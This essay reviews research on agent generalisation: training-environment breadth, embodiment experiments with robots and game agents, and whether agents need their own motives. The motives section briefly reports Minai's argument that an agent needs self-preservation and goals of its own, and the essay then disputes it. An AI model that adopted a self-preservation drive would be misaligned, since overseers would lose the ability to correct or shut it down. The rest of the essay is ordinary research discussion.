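Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with five environments and found mostly positive transfer. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game and BabyAI, a simple grid world. Each run trained a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters in one of them. Average success in the other four rose by 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger. Gains in the training environment were much larger, at 79 and 65 points in ALFWorld.

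Both experiments included training in ALFWorld and testing in WebShop. Success in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in the Meta experiment, but rose from 28.6% to 34.3% for Xi and colleagues' larger model. The base models were different. The Meta model could also barely complete tasks in WebShop until brief training shortly beforehand, so its skill may have been easier to lose. Either way, how well an environment prepares an agent for others depends partly on what the agent already knows.

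The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Training on questions and searches raised the larger model's success rate in WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training in BabyAI lowered the rate to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. The agent came to depend on the list and did badly in environments without one.

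The order of training also mattered. A model that trained in BabyAI and then on searching scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than one that trained in the opposite order. Because both models trained in the same environments, no measure of the collection's breadth could have predicted the difference.

Meta's experiment didn't show whether longer plans help, because Liu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of planning directly. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) changed environments so that the same goals took more steps. For instance, an agent that could open a document directly might now have to look up a link and prepare an export first. One strong model's success rate on 105 tasks fell from 82.9% to 5.7% after several rounds of such changes.

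They then trained three smaller models to imitate recorded attempts. In all nine comparisons, models trained on recordings from the changed environments scored 7 to 15 points higher on the original tasks than models trained on an equal number of ordinary recordings. This supports the idea that planning matters, but the two sets of recordings came from different sources, so some of the gain may reflect the quality of the recordings rather than the extra steps.

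### Invented worlds and realistic ones

Simulated environments can be useful too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a language model that simulates environments by predicting what an agent would observe after each action. It covers seven domains, including web search, phone apps and computer terminals. Developers can ask for conditions that rarely occur in real systems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation, or a search that returns only some of the results so that the agent has to search again.

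The Qwen Team reports that agents improved more from training in simulation than from training in real environments alone. This fits the Meta finding that realism isn't the main factor. But the simulator was trained on more than 10 million records of interaction with real environments, so much of the variety in its simulated environments comes from real ones.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, used less realistic environments. They had AI agents write the programs for new environments, at an average cost of about $4 each, and selected 36 of them. In eight of these, words are deliberately misleading, so that poison might restore health and water might damage it. A language model therefore can't rely on what it has read and has to find out what things do.

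Zhang and colleagues used the collection to compare ways for an agent to improve itself, such as rewriting its own instructions or code after reviewing its past attempts. Methods that raised scores by about 8 points in a group of six environments raised them by only about 3 when applied to all 36. Scores improved substantially when the method could vary by environment. The comparison measured improvement within each environment and did not test agents in unseen ones. The results suggest that a broad world may require an agent to have several ways of learning.

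In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) argue that training environments should be realistic. Their environment, Corecraft, simulates customer support at a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. Experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the model in the Meta experiment. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, its success rate on new Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

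The model also improved on tests outside its training environment: by 7.4 points on customer service for a different shop, by 4.5 points on calling several software functions at once, and by 6.8 points (from 18.8% to 25.6%) on Tool Decathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing servers and marking coursework. The Tool Decathlon result is a fairly clear case of cross-domain generalisation from a single environment.

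It isn't clear that realism caused the generalisation. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which builds such environments, and they leave a comparison with simplified versions to future work. Corecraft also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to any one request, and many of its tasks take several steps. Liu and colleagues identified the same two features in Sokoban. A version with as many records and equally long tasks, but about imaginary objects with made-up names, would test whether the shop's resemblance to a real one matters.

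### Count, coverage and richness

People may call a training world broad because it contains many environments (count), because these require many different abilities (coverage), or because a single environment gives the agent a lot to take in and plan for (richness). Each of these can change without the others. Adding the spiral puzzle to the rotation puzzle increases count but hardly affects coverage. Dividing 20,000 programming problems among four types increases coverage without adding any problems. Adding a blue wall makes a state richer without changing count or coverage.

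Coverage is closest to breadth as defined at the start. If generalisation depends on this kind of breadth, adding environments should help only when they require new abilities. RLVE's collection of 256 puzzles very probably required more abilities than its collection of four, which would explain why the larger collection worked better. But in a large pool of image environments, each addition may require few new abilities and create another chance of conflict.

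The results on richness suggest that a single demanding environment may provide some of the generalisation people expect from a broad world. Training on a puzzle with one box can preserve an agent's other skills better than training in a simulated household, and training in one simulated shop can improve an agent's work on servers. This is some evidence against the claim that only breadth produces generality, but it is limited because every model in these experiments had already learned from an enormous variety of text. Training in Corecraft may have taught GLM 4.6 to manage servers, or to check its work and apply what it had already read about them.

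To test the effect of coverage separately from the number of environments, researchers could train one model on sixteen environments that require nearly the same abilities and another on sixteen that require very different ones. The two sets would need states and tasks of equal length, and the models would need the same amount of practice in each environment. Researchers would also have to choose the test environments before anyone drew up the list of abilities. Starting both models from random parameters would remove the advantage of pretraining on text, but the environments would then have to be simple enough for a network to learn without earlier training on language.

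## Whether a body helps

Several years before these experiments with language models, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained small agents from random parameters. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), they gave the agents the same task in a flat world and in a three-dimensional room, then compared how well the agents handled new objects.

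People who think a body matters can mean different things. Some may mean that no agent without a body could become generally intelligent. Others may mean only that a body makes learning more efficient, so an agent without one needs more data or learns less from the same data. Others may think an agent needs a body only for physical skills, such as loading a dishwasher.

### The same task in a flat world and in a room

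The agents practised lifting ten objects but practised putting only three of them on a bed. Hill and colleagues then told the agents to put the other seven on the bed.

Some agents worked on a nine-by-nine grid, which they saw from directly above, and picked up an object by moving onto its square. Others worked in a simulated room, which they saw in first-person view, and had to look around, grip objects and carry them. A third group worked on the grid but saw only a five-by-five area, which scrolled to keep the agent at its centre.

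| World | What the agent saw | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whole room from above | 40% |
| Grid | Nearby squares, centred on the agent | 60% |
| Grid | Whole room, centred on the agent | 64% |
| 3D room | The view from its own position | 63% |

Going from the flat world to the room raised success by 23 percentage points. Centring the view raised it by 20 points without adding a third dimension, gravity or anything like a hand.

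To see why the point of view matters so much, suppose the bed is one square to the agent's right. That can happen in 72 places on the grid, and each looks different from above. In a view centred on the agent, the bed always appears just to the right of the middle. What the agent learns about reaching the bed in one corner of the room therefore applies in the others, and is easier to reuse when the agent is carrying something new.

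Hill and colleagues also considered whether the small scrolling window helped by hiding part of the room, which would force the agent to remember things. They ruled this out by enlarging the window until the whole room was always visible. Success stayed about the same, at 64%. They also checked whether the overhead agents struggled because a carried object covered the agent in the picture, but making the agent visible behind the object didn't help.

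Each condition had only five agents, and their scores on the grid varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points in both the original and the scrolling version. The 20-point improvement is only just statistically significant by the usual test, although the result with the larger window supports it.

The agents with the overhead view acted from inside the room but saw it from outside. Agents did better with the scrolling view, which matched what they saw to where they acted, although they took longer to learn the tasks they practised. This is evidence that one feature of having a body, perceiving from the position you act from, helps an agent get more out of its practice. It isn't evidence that a body is necessary, because a programmer can provide the same feature by drawing the picture differently.

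A body also lets an agent move, which gives it more to look at. In another experiment, an agent faced two objects and had to go to a specified one, such as a red hat. It had practised with red things and with hats, but never with a red hat. Agents that could walk around chose correctly every time. A network of nearly the same design, which saw only the opening image and answered "left" or "right", was correct 80% of the time. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many views an agent gets as it moves. But the agents also learned from rewards, while the other network learned from correct answers. And if the variety of views explains the difference, footage from someone else's walk might work just as well.

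The number of objects mattered at least as much as the kind of world. In a similar task in the 3D room, agents that had practised putting about twenty objects in place instead of three succeeded with new ones more than 90% of the time. Practising with more words also helped agents with the word "not". An agent told to find something that was not a box had to look at the other of two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. Agents that had practised this with 6 words succeeded with new objects 40% of the time, compared with 60% for 40 words and 78% for 100. The agents with 6 words had probably learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects they had practised with. The agents had the same body in every run, so the improvement came from the wider range of practice.

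### New games for an agent that already has language

Hill's agents had no prior training, whereas Google DeepMind's embodied agent SIMA 2 starts from a language model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial video games. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of people playing, then practised by reinforcement learning. Its input is what a player would see on the screen, and it acts with a keyboard and mouse.

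The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained in, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about running a Viking village. In both, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26 at least some of the time. The tasks were hard for people too. Players who knew video games but not these two succeeded on their first attempt at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks.

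This is cross-domain generalisation, though the new domain is not very different from the training ones. ASKA has unfamiliar menus and rules, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering wood, making tools and fighting. One training game, Valheim, is also about Viking survival.

Part of SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1 came from its language model, Gemini. SIMA 1 had trained in most of the same worlds, but it had learned language only from descriptions of people's play. SIMA 2 could draw on everything Gemini had learned from text, which presumably includes a great deal about Minecraft. It could also read the label on an unfamiliar button and work out what it did.

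But the language model could hardly play without the extra training. Gemini Flash-Lite alone succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. A model may be able to state that mining coal takes a pickaxe without being able to produce the mouse movements that bring the pickaxe to the rock. Generalisation seems to have depended on combining Gemini with training on the games, since neither produced much alone. However, SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training than SIMA 1, including examples that linked reasoning to actions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of adding Gemini.

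After training on text and recordings of other games, SIMA 2 could improve further by learning from its own attempts. In one experiment in the game ASKA, it practised a fixed set of tasks while another Gemini model scored the results. By that model's scoring, it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first and all of them by the end. In another experiment, it practised finding things in computer-generated city scenes, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes as well.

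The training did not improve the agent's general reasoning. On the SIMA Team's tests that involve no body, the finished agent scored 15.4% lower than the original model in mathematics, 19.5% lower in science and 8.4% lower in programming, even though the training had included ordinary Gemini data to prevent forgetting. If bodies were important for abstract thought, embodied practice in ten worlds might have raised these scores a little. Forgetting could have hidden a small benefit, but the result fits the view that embodied practice mainly teaches embodied skills.

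### Varying the rooms, the objects and the bodies

Sensors and effectors might also matter because of the variety they bring. With robots, researchers can change what an agent senses without changing how much it practises. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes such an experiment with two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. People used a hand-held gripper to record demonstrations in up to 32 locations, with up to 32 objects of the same type and up to 120 demonstrations of each. Networks trained to imitate these demonstrations then controlled a real robot arm as it attempted the tasks with new objects, in new locations, or both.

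Adding locations and objects improved performance by an approximate power law:

$$1 - S = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

$S$ is the robot's score, with a maximum of 1, so the left side is how far it falls short. $N$ is the number of training locations, objects, or location-object pairs. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, and $\alpha$ is negative. If $\alpha$ is −0.5, for example, four times as many locations halves the shortfall. With 32 pairs, the robot scored 0.93 at placing the mouse. The study predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs.

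The gains from adding demonstrations followed no such law. More recordings of the same mug in the same kitchen helped at first, but soon made hardly any difference. Fifty demonstrations for each of 32 object-environment pairs were enough to reach success rates of 85% to 92.5% on four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging chargers. For two of these tasks, four people recorded all the demonstrations in a single afternoon.

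This is good evidence that a robot learns more from varied experience than from repeated experience. But each network learned only one task, so the results show only in-domain generalisation. For example, a robot that can pour water in any kitchen may be unable to fold a towel.

The same study also shows how much a robot can gain from learning that involves no body. Its networks started with an image processor that had already been trained on a large collection of pictures, and this processor was adjusted during training on the robot's demonstrations. The robot then scored 0.90 at pouring. The score was 0.03 when the image processor was trained on the demonstrations alone, and 0.00 when it was trained on the pictures but not adjusted afterwards. With this amount of data, the robot therefore needed both the pictures, which no robot had acted on, and the adjustment to its own task.

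Other researchers have varied the body by giving one controller many bodies, the test suggested earlier for anyone who counts the body as part of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) similarly treats the body as another variable that an agent should generalise across.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Their bodies also differed in proportions, number of knees and how far the joints could bend. A fifth of the bodies were kept for testing. For each of the others, a separate network learned to walk by reinforcement learning. A single network, given a description of every joint, then learned to imitate all these networks.

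Within each class, training on all the bodies instead of 5% of them could double the reward on unseen bodies. Four-legged and six-legged robots stopped improving at around 100 training bodies, while humanoids, which fall over more easily, kept improving. Adding more walking data from only 5% of the bodies soon stopped helping. The final network also controlled two real robots it had never trained on, a four-legged one and a humanoid, though it did worse with the humanoid. When the researchers restricted one of the four-legged robot's knees, the robot settled into a stable limp.

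Training on all three classes of body gave 2 to 5 times as much reward on a mixed test as training on one. This doesn't show that practice with six legs makes an agent any better with two, because a network that has only ever controlled two legs can be expected to fail with six. The internal representations of the network trained on all three grouped the bodies by class, with less clear patterns across classes, so it may have learned three skills more than one general skill.

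In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further with robot arms. They generated a million simulated arms and trained one network on successful attempts by about 800,000 of them to pick up, place, open and close objects. The network receives the position and axis of every joint as seen from each camera, so it can relate the arm's shape to the objects around it. With unseen arms in unseen scenes, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best competing system. On a real arm that it had never controlled, it completed 13 of 20 trials. Only one competitor completed any trials, and it completed 7 despite having trained on that type of arm.

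OmniAct also adapted its movements to the real arm, which had an unusually long final segment. The network sometimes stretched this segment out horizontally and turned the gripper to reach distant objects. These systems differ in much more than the number of bodies they trained on, so we can't tell from the scores how much the variety contributed. Still, the two studies make it fairly likely that practice in many bodies helps an agent control a new one, though neither tested whether it helps with anything else.

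A robot may need fewer senses than experts expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult robot challenges recalls thinking that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after more demonstrations. The extra data made up for the missing sense, which is consistent with such a sense making learning more efficient without being necessary.

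### Language models that drive robots

SIMA 2's developers concluded in 2025 that skilled action does not emerge from pretraining on text and images. But within a year, general-purpose models were controlling robots they had not been specially trained to use.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and the next best, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

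The results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Tests on real robots show rapid progress too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, and it tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in its ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed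 for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent must grow up in a body to do anything useful with one. Five practice episodes are very little experience, so most of what GPT-6.2 Astra needed must have come from elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links the original Astra's skill to a jump in spatial reasoning. OpenAI had shown it building 3D computer models of a house and a car's transmission. These demonstrations prompted people to try it with robots, and an OpenAI employee soon had it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

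Design software gives a model more than text to work with, even though it doesn't give it a body. A model that draws a gearbox, looks at the result and corrects it can sense and act in a world with spatial rules. Astra's success is therefore much stronger evidence against the need for a physical body than against the need for interaction.

The models also get help with movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without robotics training on several robots and found that success depended as much on the robot and the controls as on the model. The controls ranged from setting the force in each joint to giving commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a separate network that had already learned to walk.

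The models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. None could get a humanoid up from a collapsed position, and the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a robot arm. Slowness alone can't explain this, because the simulation was paused while the models worked out each command. They would do worse in real time, since keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced one every few seconds.

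The same models could find their way through simple environments and move objects much more successfully when a trained controller handled the joints. But that controller had learned from the movements of a real or simulated body, so the system as a whole had embodied experience even though the language model did not. A trained arm controller combined with a language model generally did worse than the controller alone, although the strongest models helped with tasks that the controller could not do by itself.

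The original Astra had a similar division of labour, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The model chose where the gripper should go, and separate software calculated the joint angles using geometry rather than experience. With this arrangement, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

These failures suggest that practice in a body still matters most where success depends on physical contact. A robot can put a block in a bowl even if its aim is off by a few centimetres, but a puzzle piece catches on the edge and a wet shirt changes shape as the robot lifts it. People rarely write down how they handle such problems, so a model that learned mainly from text would have little information about them.

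Practice in many bodies also remains an efficient way to acquire these skills. On the kinds of task that Fan and colleagues gave both systems, OmniAct succeeded in 64.7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 41.1%, or 54.8% when Astra had twice as many steps. OmniAct has only 400 million parameters, but it can do nothing except move arms, and it relies on image and language processors that other developers had already trained. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra might also have done better.

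### Trouble with seeing

If a body helped only with physical skills, models without one should do well at everything that involves no movement. But they may not do well at seeing, even though looking at a picture requires no hands or legs.

In the training experiments with image environments described earlier, the model at first succeeded less than half as often when it saw pictures as when it read descriptions of the same scenes. The SIMA Team also listed reliable visual understanding of complex 3D scenes among the problems the whole field had yet to solve in 2025.

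A body is one possible remedy for these errors. Hill's agents recognised new combinations of colour and shape better when they could walk up to the objects. But the pouring robot learned to see largely from pictures, and better training on images or video might fix many of the errors without a robot.

Some knowledge of space is harder to classify as either physical or abstract. In one of Berman and colleagues' tasks, a model steered a four-legged robot around a walled arena and then answered questions from memory about where things were. A trained controller handled the walking, and the model answered only in words. Yet the models in these tests were unreliable whenever they had to remember a layout or track their own position. They might learn to do this by moving about more, or from maps, floor plans and film of other people's journeys. Nobody has compared these two kinds of training with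 the same model and the same amount of data, so it is still unclear whether learning through a body works better, even for these spatial skills.

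## Whether an agent needs motives of its own

An agent with a suitable body, or enough text to make up for the lack of one, may still need something to pursue. Minai argues that an agent without curiosity, self-preservation or goals of its own could not succeed in a complex world. But GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot with a robot's arms when testers set it that task.

### Motives that compete for attention

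In Sloman's theory, people have many motivators that don't all serve one overall goal, and they have too little time and attention for all of them. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that a mind might sort them by first giving each new goal a quick, rough rating of its importance and urgency, called its *insistence*. A filter keeps out goals with low insistence, and it becomes stricter when the agent is busy with something important. For example, someone carrying a pan of boiling water will ignore an itch but not a child's scream.

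The agent may then spend longer assessing the goals that get past the filter. It can consider how important each goal is, what pursuing it would require, whether it is unusually easy to pursue now, and how soon the agent must act. Some goals have a deadline, such as catching a five o'clock train. Others lose value gradually, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late.

Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that a single number could rank all these goals. Someone may want to go running for their health and to have dinner with friends, and have no common scale for comparing the two. Reinforcement learning puts everything on one scale, the reward. Sloman (2009) contrasts the two approaches in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*. In his view, as Beaudoin explains in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, many separate processes in a mind produce motives.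 A person remembers an unanswered email or notices a flaw in an argument, and wants to do something about it, without first calculating which action would bring the most reward.

Unlike the other two kinds of motivator, reward signals and assigned goals, a drive is part of the agent and keeps producing goals. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* gives the examples of physiological and social needs, which lead an agent to form explicit goals as situations arise. A reward signal adjusts the agent during training, but the agent need not want or even perceive it. Every reinforcement learning agent has a reward signal by definition, so the open question is whether a general agent also needs drives.

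Drives and rewards can be hard to tell apart. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people do it for its own sake rather than for a prize or a good grade. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) asks whether a learning machine could have something similar. For instance, designers can add a reward for reaching states the agent has rarely visited, which makes it act as if it were curious.

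### Running out of things to learn

Curiosity would be essential if agents stopped improving without it. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that a learner must keep finding new problems to keep becoming more general. An agent that has mastered a fixed environment has nothing left to learn from it, and an agent is also unlikely to learn much from an environment far beyond its abilities.

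The training method GRPO shows why, because a model learns from it only when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail. With eight independent attempts and a chance of success $p$ on each, the probability of getting such a mixture is:

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If the model succeeds half the time, the probability is 99%. If it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, the probability is only 7.7%. As an agent improves, tasks that used to teach it a lot become too easy. A fixed collection therefore runs out of useful tasks, unless its tasks can get harder as the agent improves, as RLVE's do.

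Jiang and colleagues call one model more general than another, for a given set of tasks, if it reaches a passing standard on more of them and does at least as well on every other task that the second model passes. They call a system that keeps becoming more general an "increasingly general intelligence", and claim that such a system arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration drives it. Open-ended exploration is a search for new problems that never stops broadening what the system can do.

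The "only if" half is close to true by definition, since a system can hardly keep mastering new kinds of problem forever without meeting any. But it is about endless improvement, and someone who stopped learning at thirty could still cope with a wide range of problems. Most people would call that person generally intelligent. The claim applies to general intelligence only because Jiang and colleagues equate general intelligence with continual improvement. They have a good reason to care about improvement, because a model that never gets new data gradually falls out of date.

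The paper's own examples contradict the "if" half of the claim. An agent could face endless new mazes and learn only how to solve mazes. An agent that mastered the video game Minecraft still could not drive a car. Jiang and colleagues accept that open-ended learning does not by itself imply general intelligence, and say that the search must also stay close to tasks people care about.

The maze solver also undermines their claim that an increasingly general system will eventually overtake any system that isn't becoming more general. If it masters a new maze every day, it is always more general than it was the day before. But it never becomes more general than a chess program, because their definition would require it to match the program at chess.

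Their proposal for choosing tasks deals with this problem. Leaving out the weights, it gives each candidate task a score:

$$\text{Score} = \text{learning potential} + \text{diversity} - \text{distance from useful tasks}$$

A task has high learning potential if the agent has room to improve at it, can learn it efficiently, and can solve it without forgetting the solutions to other tasks. Another maze would score badly on diversity if the agent had already trained on thousands of them, and a game with meaningless rules would be too far from anything useful. The formula doesn't require the agent to choose the tasks itself, and Jiang and colleagues allow people, other programs and generative models to take part in the search.

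They also argue against leaving the choice to an agent's existing preferences, because an agent that simply follows what has worked for it can make its own world narrower. Suppose a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, and gets better at using them. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even if they have better deals.

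### Who chose the tasks in XLand

DeepMind had already built a large system for choosing tasks automatically. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. Each task combined a layout, a game and the behaviour of any other players. There were more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible layouts on a nine-by-nine grid of tiles and more than 10<sup>37</sup> possible two-player games. A player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to stand near a yellow one while an opponent was in sight.

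The agents did not choose their goals. Each agent received a description of its goal along with its view of the world, and did not observe the reward. A separate program proposed training tasks and tested each one by having the agent and a player that moved at random attempt it ten times each. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored very well but usually beat the random player by some margin, and the random player did badly. This removed tasks that were too easy, too hard, or solvable by accident. The thresholds changed during training.

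For the first two of five generations of agents, the researchers also changed the reward. An agent now earned a reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. Under the ordinary reward, disturbing the world was risky because it might undo a goal the agent had already met. The new reward encouraged agents to move things around and see what happened, which is a little like curiosity, except that it came from the designers.

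The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the held-out tasks, including all those that humans could do. It could also play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had not trained on. In a test of early training, agents with neither the task filter nor the altered reward learned no meaningful behaviour.

Earning some reward is a weak test, since the agent only had to meet its goal for one of 900 time steps. Its median score is more impressive, at 112% of a reference level based on other trained agents. XLand also covered a much narrower range of abilities than its enormous number of games suggests, because all the games used the same controls, objects in three colours and four shapes, and a few relations such as "near", "on" and "holding".

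### An agent that learned to experiment

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that the agent might have to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. These rules expanded the task space to more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. The new agent, AdA, attempted each task several times in a row. It remembered its earlier attempts, but its network's parameters stayed fixed during testing.

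The researchers tested two methods of selecting training tasks against random selection. One was a filter like XLand's, which compared AdA with a player that did nothing. The other kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, meaning those where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible performance. Both methods worked much better than random selection, and the archive worked best. Agents also did better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, especially those with large networks.

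On 1,000 held-out tasks, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand for AdA and human players. AdA improved with practice at least as quickly as the people did, although some players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had not learned to handle them even with billions of tasks.

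AdA was rewarded only for meeting its goals, yet it learned to experiment. In its first attempts at a task it tried different combinations of objects, and once it found one that worked, it repeated the solution more efficiently. Training reinforced this early experimenting because it helped AdA earn more reward later. Curious behaviour therefore doesn't require a separate drive to explore, at least when an agent gets several attempts at the same problem.

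### Models that set their own problems

In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single language model both set tasks and solve them. Their system, *Absolute Zero*, invents small programming problems, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. It then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers.

The model earns a reward for setting problems as well as for solving them. The reward for setting a problem is one minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always fails. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and a problem solved in six of eight earns 0.25. The model therefore learns to set problems that are hard but solvable.

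Zhao and colleagues gave the model no human-written training problems at this stage, but it outperformed similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of them. Its average score on mathematics tests rose by more than ten points, although it had practised only with code. However, the model had already learned from a large amount of text, and although it set its own problems, the researchers had chosen the domain in advance by limiting it to three types of problem.

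All three systems needed a supply of varied tasks at a suitable difficulty. A separate program selected them for the XLand agents and AdA, while *Absolute Zero* wrote its own because training rewarded it for doing so. None of this shows that an agent needs drives. Researchers could test whether choosing its own tasks helps an agent become more general by training two copies of the same model for the same amount of time. One would set its own tasks, and the other would get tasks of equal difficulty and variety from a separate program.

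### Acting alone for a long time

Even if an agent can learn without motives of its own, it may need them later, when it works for months with nobody to tell it what to do next. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, considers an organism that has many needs, can attend to only one thing at a time, and lives in an unpredictable world. Such an organism needs a way to finish with one goal and move on to the next, so that no goal takes over, and a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. Simon thought this interruption mechanism had the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

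Beaudoin's essay describes a household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. The robot should stop and call for help. Beaudoin counts getting help as a new top-level goal of the robot's own, because it does nothing to clean the floor. But a robot with a standing instruction to keep its owner safe would do the same, so a robot's behaviour alone would not show whether the goal was its own.

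The robot nursemaid also has to rank its goals, although its designers gave it the single job of looking after the babies. It has to do so partly because the infirmary works well for only three babies at a time. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that an agent needs some of the same machinery to manage the subgoals of a single goal, especially when something unexpected happens. So an agent that acts alone for long has to rank goals, but the goal they all serve can come from somebody else.

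But instructions don't cover everything. Suppose the nursemaid's owner tells it to keep the babies warm and save electricity, then leaves for a year. The nursemaid may remember that it is winter, which is the kind of lasting information some agents must keep, according to Nayebi's theorem. It may still not know how much electricity a slightly warmer room is worth. Something has to settle that, whether a weighting from the designers, a preference that training happened to produce, or a drive.

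Whether such a preference is the agent's own is partly a question of definition. People did not choose to feel hunger, but they count it among their own motives. For an agent in a broad world, it matters more whether its preferences lead it to act sensibly in situations that nobody foresaw. Drives that suited a narrow world might guide it no better in those situations than a list of instructions would.
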